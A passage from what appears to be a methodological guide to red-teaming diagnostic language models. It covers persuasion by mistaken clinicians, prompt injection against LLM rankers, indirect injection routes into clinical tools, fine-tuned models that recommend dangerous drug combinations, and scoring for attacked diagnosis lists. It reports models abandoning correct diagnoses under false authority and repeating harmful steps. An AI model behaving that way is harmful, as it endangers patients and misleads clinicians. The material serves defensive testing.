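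For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inclusion rose from 74.8% to 75.8% on the older cases and fell from 66.0% to 58.5% on the newer ones. Each group contains only 20 to 43 cases for most models, and the groups may differ in difficulty. Even so, the overall average of 5.4 points may understate the effect on cases a model has never seen.

This also complicates comparisons between models. All 61 cases appeared after the training data for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 ended, so neither model could have memorized the answers. The lack of memorized answers probably explains only a small part of GPT-4o's 29.8-point drop, since apart from Llama, no other model with a known training cutoff lost more than 12 points on newer cases.

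### Repeating harmful advice

The mistaken opinions also included recommended next steps, such as unnecessary procedures or delays to treatment. Clinicians rated the harm each step could cause, using World Health Organization categories. Lopez and colleagues removed the harmless steps, which left 246. The number of steps in each category below is inferred from the published percentages.

| Possible harm | Steps | Average over models: repeated in any of 20 runs | Average over models: repeated in most runs | GPT-4o, any run | GPT-5 high, any run | Gemini 3 Pro high, any run |
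|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, the share of steps repeated fell steadily as the possible harm increased. GPT-4o was an exception and repeated about 90% of the severe steps at least once. The death category is so small that a single step changes a model's result by almost 4 percentage points.

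The "any run" figures overstate the clinician's influence, because a step counts if it appears in just one of 20 runs, and the model might have recommended it anyway. So Lopez and colleagues also measured how much more often the harmful steps appeared with the clinician's mistaken opinion than without it. The increase was 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o. For Gemini 3 Pro it was at most about half a point, even though that model repeated 39.0% of the mild steps at least once.

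A single-item measure would miss this damage completely, because a list can keep the correct diagnosis while the plan beneath it becomes dangerous.

### Separating harmful switches from helpful ones

An altered input can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The correct-to-wrong rate is the share of initially correct cases that become wrong, and the wrong-to-correct rate is the share of initially wrong cases that become correct. If a is the accuracy on the clean cases, w the correct-to-wrong rate and c the wrong-to-correct rate, then

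change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × w

If a model has a clean accuracy of 70%, and an attack makes 10% of its correct answers wrong and 5% of its wrong answers correct, accuracy falls by 5.5 points, although 8.5% of cases switched between correct and wrong. For ranked lists, "correct" can mean that the reference diagnosis comes first or that it is anywhere in the top k.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, measured the two rates separately. They used 308 multiple-choice questions with five options each, so the results apply to single answers, not lists. In one experiment, GPT-4o answered first and a clinician then disagreed, arguing for one of the four wrong options if GPT-4o was right and for the correct option if it was wrong.

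| What accompanied the clinician's answer | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional status | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| A supporting argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The arguments for the correct answers came with the questions. GPT-4o itself wrote the false arguments in advance, from a prompt that presented the wrong option as correct. A convincing argument, true or false, had far more influence than professional status.

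The two rates have different denominators because GPT-4o was initially right on 216 questions and wrong on 92. With a supporting argument, a wrong-to-correct rate of 93.5% means 86 corrected answers, while a correct-to-wrong rate of 31.2% means about 67 lost ones. The first rate is three times the second, but it produces only about 28% more switches. Assuming the clinician is equally likely to be right whether GPT-4o was initially right or wrong, these arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the clinician were right more than about 44% of the time.

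Zhu and colleagues define the persuasion rate as how often the model switches to the clinician's answer when the two initially differ. This rate combines switches from wrong to correct answers with switches from correct to wrong ones. When the prompt described a clinician as having been right in all nine previous cases, GPT-4o's persuasion rate was 18.8%, but its wrong-to-correct rate was 59.1% and its correct-to-wrong rate was 12.0%.

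Correct advice can also lower a model's accuracy. When the prompt instead described the clinician as wrong in all nine previous cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 14.3 points if that clinician gave the correct answer. The model apparently avoided the right option because of who had suggested it. A tester who tries only wrong opinions would miss this weakness.

Lopez and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their open-ended cases. Each model chose a final diagnosis from its own list, and a clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. GPT-4o switched in 100.0% of the cases where it had been wrong and 97.0% of those where it had been right, so it nearly always adopted the clinician's diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis was correct.

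For GPT-5, more reasoning reduced harmful switches (correct to wrong) from 45.7% to 6.2%, but it also reduced helpful ones (wrong to correct) from 86.4% to 26.3%. A low correct-to-wrong rate may therefore mean only that a model rarely changes its answer, and checking this requires the wrong-to-correct rate as well.

### Whether the attacker's target moves up

For an attack meant to promote a target diagnosis, the tester can report how often the target enters the top k and how often it reaches first place. Each rate should exclude cases where the target already met that criterion on the clean list, since the attack had nothing to achieve. For an attack meant to hide a diagnosis, the equivalent measure is the loss rate.

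If panic attack was the target in the chest-pain example, the attack succeeded at top 5 but failed at top 3 and top 1. This measurement also needs the clean runs as a control. In the example with four runs per condition, panic attack was on one clean list and three attacked lists, so the attack raised its inclusion rate from 25% to 75%, or by 50 percentage points.

Counting every wrong answer as a success can hide how well a targeted attack works. Zhu and colleagues also gave models a wrong opinion along with the question, before they had answered:

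| GPT-4o's answer | Opinion from a medical student | Opinion from a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.2% | 64.9% |
| The clinician's wrong option | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| Another wrong option | 23.9% | 18.3% |

With the specialist, the clinician's option was almost three times as common, but the total share of wrong answers rose only from about 30% to 35%. Part of the increase in the clinician's option came from answers that would have been wrong anyway.

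The cutoff can change which attack seems stronger. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, planted altered passages among search results and measured how often each one ranked first or in the top five. For one small ranking model, an unrelated passage containing the user's search terms ranked first 13.0% of the time and in the top five 36.9% of the time. A relevant passage with an unrelated sentence added ranked first 0.4% of the time but in the top five 62.5% of the time. The results also included the unaltered version of that passage, which may be why the altered one rarely ranked first.

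### The same model can pass one ranking test and fail another

The success rate also depends on how the tester asks for the ranking. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, had language models rank documents by how well they answered a search query. They used three formats:

- Pairwise: choose the better of two documents.
- Setwise: choose the best of four.
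- Listwise: put four documents in order.

They ran each test without an attack, picked a document that the model had not put first, and added an adversarial instruction to it. The attack succeeded if the model then chose that document or ranked it first. These are the success rates for one type of instruction on the same collection of web-search queries:

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
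|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Qwen3-8B seems highly resistant in the pairwise test but highly vulnerable in the setwise one. Gemma-3-27B did worst in the listwise test, so no one format is the hardest for every model. A tester who asks a model to choose between two diagnoses therefore can't assume the result applies to a full list. The rates also wouldn't carry over to diagnosis, because the attacker's text in these tests was inside one of the items being ranked, and a diagnosis is only a name.

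Yin and colleagues counted only valid answers, which can change the result considerably. With another type of instruction, Llama-3.3-70B produced valid lists in 2,919 of 4,096 listwise tests, and the target came first in 1,595 of those lists. That is 54.6% of the valid lists but 38.9% of all the tests. The Flan-T5 models never produced a valid list, even without an attack, so their listwise success rate of 0% is not evidence of resistance.

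How often an attack promotes its target also doesn't measure the damage to the rest of the ranking. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues put the instructions into every irrelevant document and measured the fall in nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The attacks had promoted their targets more often on a set of encyclopedia queries than on the web-search queries, but nDCG@10 fell further on the web-search queries.

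## Which mismatches matter clinically

The mismatch count gives every lost diagnosis the same weight, so a tester has to consider how each mismatch could affect the patient to judge how harmful an attack is.

### Six kinds of mismatch

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Likely effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym that the matcher missed | "ACS" replaces "acute coronary syndrome" | None, because the list hasn't really changed |
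| Change in specificity | "Bacterial pneumonia" replaces "pneumonia" | Depends on whether the detail affects treatment |
| Swap between plausible alternatives | A strained chest muscle replaces costochondritis | Usually small |
| Loss of a likely diagnosis | Pneumonia disappears for a patient with fever and a cough | The doctor may start with the wrong tests |
| Loss of a safety-critical diagnosis | Acute coronary syndrome disappears | The doctor may not rule out an emergency |
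| Arrival of an implausible diagnosis | Psoriasis appears on the chest-pain list | Wasted attention and less trust in the tool |

The lost pulmonary embolism belongs in two rows because it was a likely diagnosis, as the model's first choice, and is also safety-critical. The new panic attack is plausible for this patient, so adding it isn't an error in itself. A tester who treated the two changes as a pair might record a mild swap between plausible alternatives, so it is safer to classify each lost or new diagnosis separately.

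Changes in specificity are the hardest to judge from the names alone. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the aorta, the body's main artery. Bleeding within its wall near the heart calls for surgery, while a tear (aortic dissection) further down usually needs only medical treatment. A less specific name could omit the detail that determines which treatment is needed.

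Wu and colleagues grade errors by their effect on care. They gave ten models real emergency cases of chest pain, with no attacker involved, and let each model order tests before submitting its diagnoses. Another model then scored the answer:

- 4 or 5: the main diagnosis is the true cause.
- 3: the true cause appears only as a secondary diagnosis, or the subtype is wrong.
- 2: the main diagnosis is wrong, but emergency care would be similar.
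- 1: the main diagnosis is wrong in a way that changes care, or the answer omits a time-critical condition that the patient has.

If the chest-pain patient has a pulmonary embolism, the clean list scores 4 or 5 and the attacked list scores 1.

An average score can't replace a separate count of dangerous misses. The dangerous-miss rate is the share of patients with a time-critical condition for whom the model's answer scored 1 or 2. Among 139 patients with such conditions, it ranged from 24.5% to 45.3% when the models received only text. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score but missed 30.2%, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a slightly lower average and missed 24.5%. The difference in misses is only eight patients and could be due to chance.

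Wu and colleagues also found that once a heart attack seemed unlikely, models missed pulmonary embolism because they never ordered the scan that detects it. A doctor whose list of diagnoses lacks pulmonary embolism could also fail to order that scan.

### When a list should change

Counting any mismatch as a successful attack assumes that the edit didn't change which list is correct. Changing "short of breath" to "breathless" adds no information, so the list should stay the same. But adding a swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg, which makes pulmonary embolism more likely. Adding that the pain gets worse when someone presses on the ribs makes costochondritis more likely. It would then be reasonable for the model to rank costochondritis higher, but the new detail wouldn't justify dropping pulmonary embolism.

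Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, describe what a good model should do. It should keep a judgement that the evidence still supports, revise one that new evidence contradicts, and match the size of the revision to the strength of the evidence. They tested this without an attacker, mainly on a small model, Qwen3-8B, which estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours:

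| What changed in the input | Average change in estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neutral information added | None |
| Known information repeated | 0.7 points in either direction |
| Breathing worse (subtle, moderate, strong) | +16.4, +30.9, +45.2 points |
| Breathing better (subtle, moderate, strong) | −11.7, −18.7, −25.6 points |
| Earlier risk estimate raised from 10% to 90%, same patient data | +26.2 points |

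The changes in breathing justified a new estimate, and the model nearly always revised its estimate in the right direction. The size of its revisions is more doubtful, because it reacted more to signs of worsening than to equally strong signs of improvement. The change in the last row is unjustified, because the patient's condition was identical and only the earlier estimate differed. A tester who counted every change as a failure would penalize the model most for responding to strong evidence that the patient was getting worse.

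The same problem affects the targeted test by Feng and colleagues. Strong misleading evidence moved models further than weak evidence did, but it should also move a careful doctor further.

One practical check is whether doctors would change their answer too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the non-adversarial triage study, three physicians judged each version of a case, and none of them saw two versions of the same case. In cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after a change in tone or gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases in which their majority verdict was stable biases this comparison in their favor.

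The study also includes the caveat that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. A doctor might order tests for both versions but suspect a different disease in each. For diagnosis lists, asking the doctors for their own lists would be better.

Rewordings that seem harmless can also add evidence by accident. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models often gave better answers after restating a patient's account in clinical language, but that they also invented plausible details when doing so. If a model adds a fever to the account, ranking pneumonia higher is justified.

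A tester can decide in advance which lists are acceptable. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends a scoring key for each case that names the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous conditions that could look similar. The key should use only the information available at that point in the case, and a defensible list should not lose marks just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't first. In an attack test, clinicians could write one key for the original text and another for the altered text. If the model's list changes in the same way as the key, the change is justified.

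### Why instability matters even without a wrong list

Some researchers would reply that a list shouldn't depend on wording at all, even if every version is acceptable. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models on questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The paper calls this instability disqualifying in the clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis.

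*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* reassigned the letters labelling ten candidate diagnoses without changing the diagnoses, their order or the evidence. The final outcome differed in 9.7–28.8% of cases, including cases where the model gave a diagnosis under only one of the two labellings. Relabelling gives no clinical reason to change a diagnosis.

Such changes matter for two reasons. Patients with the same illness could get different tests because they described it differently. Also, if several lists are acceptable, an attacker can keep rewording the case until the model produces the one they prefer, such as a list without an expensive or embarrassing diagnosis.

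Two competent doctors may write different lists for the same patient when the evidence is thin. Disqualifying a model because its final diagnosis changes between equivalent texts is reasonable, but disqualifying it because the fifth entry on its list changes seems too strict. A tester can report both how often an equivalent text changed the list and how often the change removed an important diagnosis.

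### Scoring plausibility and coverage

The pilot for *Green Shielding* shows how misleading it can be to count changes without checking their direction. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini open-ended diagnosis questions from medical exams and changed how they asked them. The changes were ordinary variations in phrasing, not attacks. Accuracy on 921 questions from a difficult set called MedXpertQA was 19.3% before any change. The last two columns here follow from the published figures:

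| Change to the question | Questions where correctness changed | Accuracy afterwards | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "is it X?" | 35.2% | 46.5% | 31% | 4% |
| Doubts the model's first answer | 24.7% | 16.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Adds urgency and anxiety | 13.4% | 18.8% | 6% | 7% |

Asking "is it X?" changed more results than any other modification tested on these questions, but accuracy more than doubled. A tester who counted every change as a success would still rank it as the strongest attack. Some of the gain may have come from a hint, because X always differed from the model's first answer and could be correct when that answer was wrong. The model also ran at a temperature of 0.7, with no control comparing repeated runs on the unmodified input, so ordinary variation probably caused some of the changes in every row.

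For their main study, they used 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) proposed reference sets for each question, and a diagnosis entered a set if at least two of them agreed:

- P, the plausible diagnoses, with at most ten from each model
- H, the highly likely ones within P
- S, the safety-critical ones within P

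If D is the set of diagnoses in a model's answer, the measures are:

Plausibility = (number in D that match something in P) / |D|

H-coverage = (number in H that match something in D) / |H|

S-coverage = (number in S that match something in D) / |S|

Breadth = |D|

Suppose, for the chest-pain patient, P contains all six diagnoses from the two lists plus aortic dissection. H contains pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome, and S contains those two and aortic dissection.

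| | Clean list | Attacked list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| H-coverage | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| S-coverage | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Breadth | 5 | 5 |

Both coverage measures fall, but the plausibility score does not detect the attack because every diagnosis on the attacked list is reasonable. If panic attack had replaced costochondritis instead, the mismatch count would also have been 1, but all four scores would have stayed the same.

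Li and colleagues then had a model rewrite each patient's question as a short, unemotional case description in the third person. These are the results before and after the rewrite:

| Model | Plausibility | H-coverage | S-coverage | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.53 → 3.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.48 → 3.42 |
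| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.62 → 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.63 → 3.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.73 → 3.55 |

Neutral rewording made every model's list more plausible, but it also made the models miss more of the likely and dangerous conditions. A tester who looked only at plausibility would therefore conclude that the rewording had improved the lists.

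But besides removing emotion, the rewrite always ended by asking for the single most likely diagnosis, which could lead a model to list fewer. When Li and colleagues neutralized only the content, such as irrelevant details, the scores barely changed. Neutralizing the format or tone had a larger effect. The fall in coverage may therefore come partly from the narrower question.

Coverage also depends on the length of the list. Instructing GPT-4.1-mini to include safety-critical possibilities raised its S-coverage, but the average number of diagnoses grew from 3.76 to 8.42. The physicians who originally answered the patients named 2.18 diagnoses on average and had an S-coverage of 16.7%. Li and colleagues think the physicians left diagnoses out to prioritize others, not because they forgot them, so low coverage alone doesn't prove that an answer is unsafe. For an attack test, the drop in coverage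 from the clean list to the attacked list is more informative than the coverage of either list alone.

The reference sets are another weak point because models built them. Two clinicians checked the sets for 50 questions, and the error rates depend heavily on whether both had to agree:

| Reference set | At least one wrong (both agree) | At least one missing (both agree) | At least one wrong (either) | At least one missing (either) |
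|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 8% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Plausible | 6% | 18% | 46% | 66% |
| Safety-critical | 2% | 20% | 16% | 56% |

The most worrying errors for an attack test are safety-critical diagnoses missing from the reference set, because an attack can remove these diagnoses from the model's list without lowering S-coverage.

### Giving dangerous diagnoses more weight

Another approach is to put importance into the distance itself. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, did this for search results, where moving a highly relevant page should count for more than moving an irrelevant one. Their weighted Kendall distance gives each item i a weight w_i and adds up

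w_i × w_j

for every pair of items whose order differs between the two rankings. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary count of reversed pairs.

The formula needs complete rankings, so we place the one missing diagnosis sixth on each chest-pain list. Suppose the two emergencies, pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome, have a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1:

| Pairs in a different order | Number of pairs | Points per pair | Total |
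|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome | 1 | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Pulmonary embolism and each of the other four | 4 | 3 × 1 | 12 |
| Costochondritis and acute coronary syndrome | 1 | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| Costochondritis and pneumonia or pericarditis | 2 | 1 × 1 | 2 |
| Panic attack and pericarditis | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |

Weighting raises the distance from 9 to 27. Pairs that include pulmonary embolism account for 78% of the weighted total, compared with 56% without weights.

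Weights can also change which attack looks worse. Consider two other attacks on the same clean list, each of which removes one diagnosis:

| | Acute coronary syndrome lost | Pneumonia lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked list | Pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, pericarditis, costochondritis, panic attack | Pulmonary embolism, acute coronary syndrome, panic attack, costochondritis, pericarditis |
| Unweighted distance | 4 | 6 |
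| Weighted distance | 12 | 6 |

Without weights, losing pneumonia looks worse because that attack also reorders the lower ranks. With weights, losing the emergency looks twice as bad.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii also multiply each pair's points by D_ij, a measure of how different the two items are. Swapping heart attack and unstable angina would then add less to the distance than swapping heart attack and costochondritis. This makes sense for a swap, but it can understate the change when a diagnosis disappears. If pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome have a D of 0.5 because both need urgent tests, and every other pair has a D of 1, the distance in the main example falls from 27 to 22.5, even though pulmonary embolism is still missing from the doctor's list.

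The weighted distance is also the same in both directions, so an attack that removes pulmonary embolism gets the same score as a change that restores it. To measure harm, a tester could divide the weight of the lost diagnoses by the total weight of the clean list. For the chest-pain attack, this gives 3/9, or 0.33, compared with 1/5, or 0.20, without weights.

### Who sets the weights

The comparison between losing acute coronary syndrome and losing pneumonia depends on a weight we made up. If emergencies have a weight of w and everything else has a weight of 1, the distances are 4w and 6, so the ranking of the two attacks reverses at w = 1.5. Pneumonia can also be fatal, and if we give it a weight of 2, the distances become 5w and 9 and the ranking reverses at w = 1.8.

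Real comparisons between models can also depend on how errors are weighted. *EarlyDx* (Li et al.) compared models on all diagnoses and on six time-critical conditions, including pulmonary embolism. The paper's own fine-tuned model had the best overall score, but it caught only 54% of the time-critical conditions, and 78% of its alerts were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 85%, but only about a quarter of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with one of these conditions, Claude would miss about 31 fewer and raise roughly 230 more false alarms. It is therefore better only if missing an emergency is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm. That estimate is rough, because Claude's figures come from 200 patients, of whom only 14 had a recorded time-critical condition.

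Researchers often set the weights themselves. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects and combined the scores with these weights:

- Diagnosis: 0.30
- Differential diagnosis: 0.10
- Clinical reasoning: 0.30
- Patient safety: 0.30

If an attack cut the differential score from 5 to 1 and left the other scores unchanged, the combined score would fall by only 0.4. The study's second version of the combined score omits reasoning and gives the differential a weight of 0.20, so the same attack would lower the combined score by 0.8. The weights didn't affect which model came first in the study, because GPT-5.1 led on all four aspects. They matter when models or attacks do worse on different aspects.

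Some benchmarks use strict rules for dangerous conditions. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a case scores 100 on the safety measure if it passes every applicable safety-critical rule, and 0 otherwise. *ClinDEF* (2025) gives up to 10 points for a differential diagnosis but 0 if it leaves out the most dangerous condition that fits the symptoms. These rules keep a high average from hiding a lethal omission. But an all-or-nothing score is the same whether the list omits one emergency or three, and a model can avoid failing by listing every possible emergency.

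Someone also has to decide which conditions are dangerous enough to qualify. Wu and colleagues named five for chest pain, and *EarlyDx* named six for emergency admissions in general. Only heart attack and pulmonary embolism are on both lists.

*Green Shielding* suggests letting clinicians or users set the weights according to the risks they will accept. This is better than leaving the choice to whoever runs the attack, but the clinicians who checked its reference sets often disagreed, so one set of weights is unlikely to satisfy everyone. A tester can ask several clinicians for weights before the attack and report how the result changes with each set. Publishing how many diagnoses of each kind were lost, and naming the safety-critical ones, would also let readers apply their own weights.

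## Testing a clinical decision support system

Clinical decision support systems are software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient, and a ranked list of diagnoses is one common output. Dropping a diagnosis from the list harms the patient only if its absence changes what the doctor does. An altered list can affect care only if the system displays the part that changed and the doctor reads and relies on it.

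Suppose an attack removes pulmonary embolism from 10% of the lists it reaches. Doctors open the list for half of those patients, and one doctor in five wouldn't think of pulmonary embolism without the reminder. If these events are independent, the attack causes the doctor to miss the diagnosis in 10% × 50% × 20% = 1% of attacked cases. Comparing clean and attacked lists measures only the 10%.

### What doctors do with a list

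Digital Health Insights, citing the American Medical Association, reports that more than 80% of doctors use AI, with 17% using it for diagnosis.

There is little evidence on how far down a ranked list of diagnoses clinicians read. The most useful figures come from 102,059 virtual primary care visits described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. Clinicians chose the AI's first diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and a lower one in another 23.3%. In the rest, they chose a diagnosis that wasn't on the list. A test of the first diagnosis alone would ignore the entries that clinicians chose in nearly a quarter of visits. However, clinicians could see the list while deciding and might have reached the same diagnosis without it, so the figures show how often they agreed with the AI, not how often it influenced them. The 23.3% figure also combines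 all ranks below the first.

Trials give mixed evidence on whether doctors benefit from good suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when doctors could use GPT-4, even though GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors using it. Doctors who often ignore a model's good suggestions may also ignore some of the bad ones that an adversarial input causes.

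### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

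| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the drop in correct first diagnoses for them would be about 37 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. The comparison is still useful because an attack on a working system would also replace good advice with bad.

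Warning physicians that a model's recommendation may be wrong can reduce the harm it does. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

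The traffic light may work less well against an attack on the case text. In the trial, the errors were in the recommendations. If someone alters the case and the rating models also read the altered version, the changes could mislead all of them at once.

Doctors can't always tell when to distrust an AI's output. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians each judged whether to trust the AI's output in 20 cases, and were right 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when that judgement was right and 20.8% when it was wrong. Part of this gap may arise because difficult cases are harder both to diagnose and to judge the AI on.

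A study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, shows why the baseline matters. Doctors and medical students diagnosed images first without advice and then with invented AI advice, which was correct for 18 images and wrong for three. They did worse on the three images with wrong advice, but they had also done worse on them before seeing any advice. Only the increase in that gap after they saw the advice can be due to it.

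The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two errors that doctors can make when they rely too much on automated suggestions. They can follow incorrect advice, or they can fail to act because nothing prompted them to. Removing pulmonary embolism from a list could cause the second error. The trials above measured the overall effect of wrong recommendations, so they don't show how often a doctor would overlook an emergency because it was missing from an otherwise reasonable list.

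### Where altered text could enter

An attacker doesn't need access to the model if they can change something it reads:

| Source of the text | Who could alter it | Why a doctor might not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's message or symptom form | The patient, or someone using their account | Doctors expect patients' accounts to contain mistakes |
| Note copied from an earlier visit | Anyone who could edit the original | The text looks like part of the established record |
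| Document the system retrieves | Anyone who can edit the source | The doctor may never open it |
| Colleague's opinion | A mistaken or dishonest colleague | It comes from a trusted person |
| Software between the doctor and the model | Someone who has compromised a plug-in or connection | The doctor's screen may still show the original text |

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct prompt injection, which comes from the user's prompt, from indirect injection. Retrieved documents and copied notes are indirect routes because the user didn't write the harmful text in them.

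Published success rates are often measured for one particular route of attack. Lee and colleagues simulated their attacks with a webhook, an automated connection between two programs. Yang and colleagues gave models real patient notes with either normal or malicious instructions. GPT-4 recommended dangerous drug combinations for 80.60% of patients with the malicious instructions, compared with 0.50% with the normal ones. An attacker who can only edit a patient's message doesn't control those instructions, so this result may overstate what they could achieve.

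Yang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-4o on harmful examples, which is an attack on the model rather than its input. The version trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 80.20% on a medical exam benchmark, compared with 80.83% for a version trained on clean examples. A hospital therefore couldn't detect this kind of tampering from exam scores.

### How realistic the tests are

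Chang and colleagues judged that only 11 of the 33 robustness studies in their review clearly mimicked plausible clinical situations. Their reasons for marking studies down include "Workflow Violation" and "Intentional Misrepresentation". A workflow violation is a good reason to doubt that a result applies to a hospital. Intentional misrepresentation is less of a problem for a security test, because attackers misrepresent things on purpose.

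Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, use three levels of plausibility. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 with automated attackers that altered health questions:

| Plausibility | What the change represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | An event likely to happen in ordinary use | A typing error in a test result, or a patient's false belief |
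| Medium | A situation resembling a real pressure | Irrelevant details about a relative |
| Low | A logical puzzle that tests the model's limits | Asking which treatment is not appropriate |

The most plausible changes were not always the most effective. On exam questions, reversing the question was the most effective single change, with an average success rate of 60%, but it has low plausibility. On a separate set of questions on topics such as triage and treatment, adding one sentence that appealed to a common bias, for example by citing a senior doctor's opinion, changed 81.1% of answers. Rewriting the patient's words in another language or style changed 23.9%. Both changes rate as highly plausible. These questions deliberately gave little detail, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a worse one.

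In their best-known result, 94% of previously correct exam answers failed under attack. The attacker had up to five rounds and could make six kinds of change, three of which have low plausibility, so the figure doesn't show how often a realistic alteration would succeed.

A second experiment, closer to clinical use, tested one altered version of each of 192 open-ended health questions, using only medium- and high-plausibility changes. Six leading models failed an average of 76% of the time, meaning that the new answer broke a rule the original answer had followed. When Pan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times on three models, the standard deviation of the failure rates was at most 5.3 points. This shows that the result is repeatable, but not how often a second answer to the unaltered question would break the same rule.

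Two physicians also checked 100 altered questions of each kind in this experiment and judged 92% to 97% of them valid. A hospital could use the same check to remove alterations that make the original answer inappropriate.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool for patients who arrive at its emergency department with chest pain. The tool reads the nurse's note and a message the patient types on arrival, then shows the doctor five diagnoses. The testers write this plan before running any attack:

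1. Define the threat. Someone can add up to 40 words to the patient's message, once, without seeing the resulting list. They want to remove an emergency from it, and the added words falsely claim that another doctor has found a harmless cause.
2. Collect the cases. Each comes from a different recent patient and has never appeared in print. Clinicians record the reference diagnosis and the one emergency that the doctor most needs to exclude. They also confirm that this emergency belongs on the list with or without the added words.
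3. Screen the cases. The testers run each unaltered case five times and keep it if the emergency is on all five lists. They continue until they have 300 cases.
4. Set the cutoff. The tool displays five diagnoses, so k is 5. If doctors had to click to see more than three, the main cutoff would be 3.
5. Choose the matcher. A language model pairs the names one to one. A clinician who doesn't know which lists come from the attack checks each distinct pair of names involving an emergency.
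6. Run the controls. Every case gets five new unaltered runs, five with a harmless addition of the same length and five with the attack. The testers mix the order and use the same software and settings as the hospital will.
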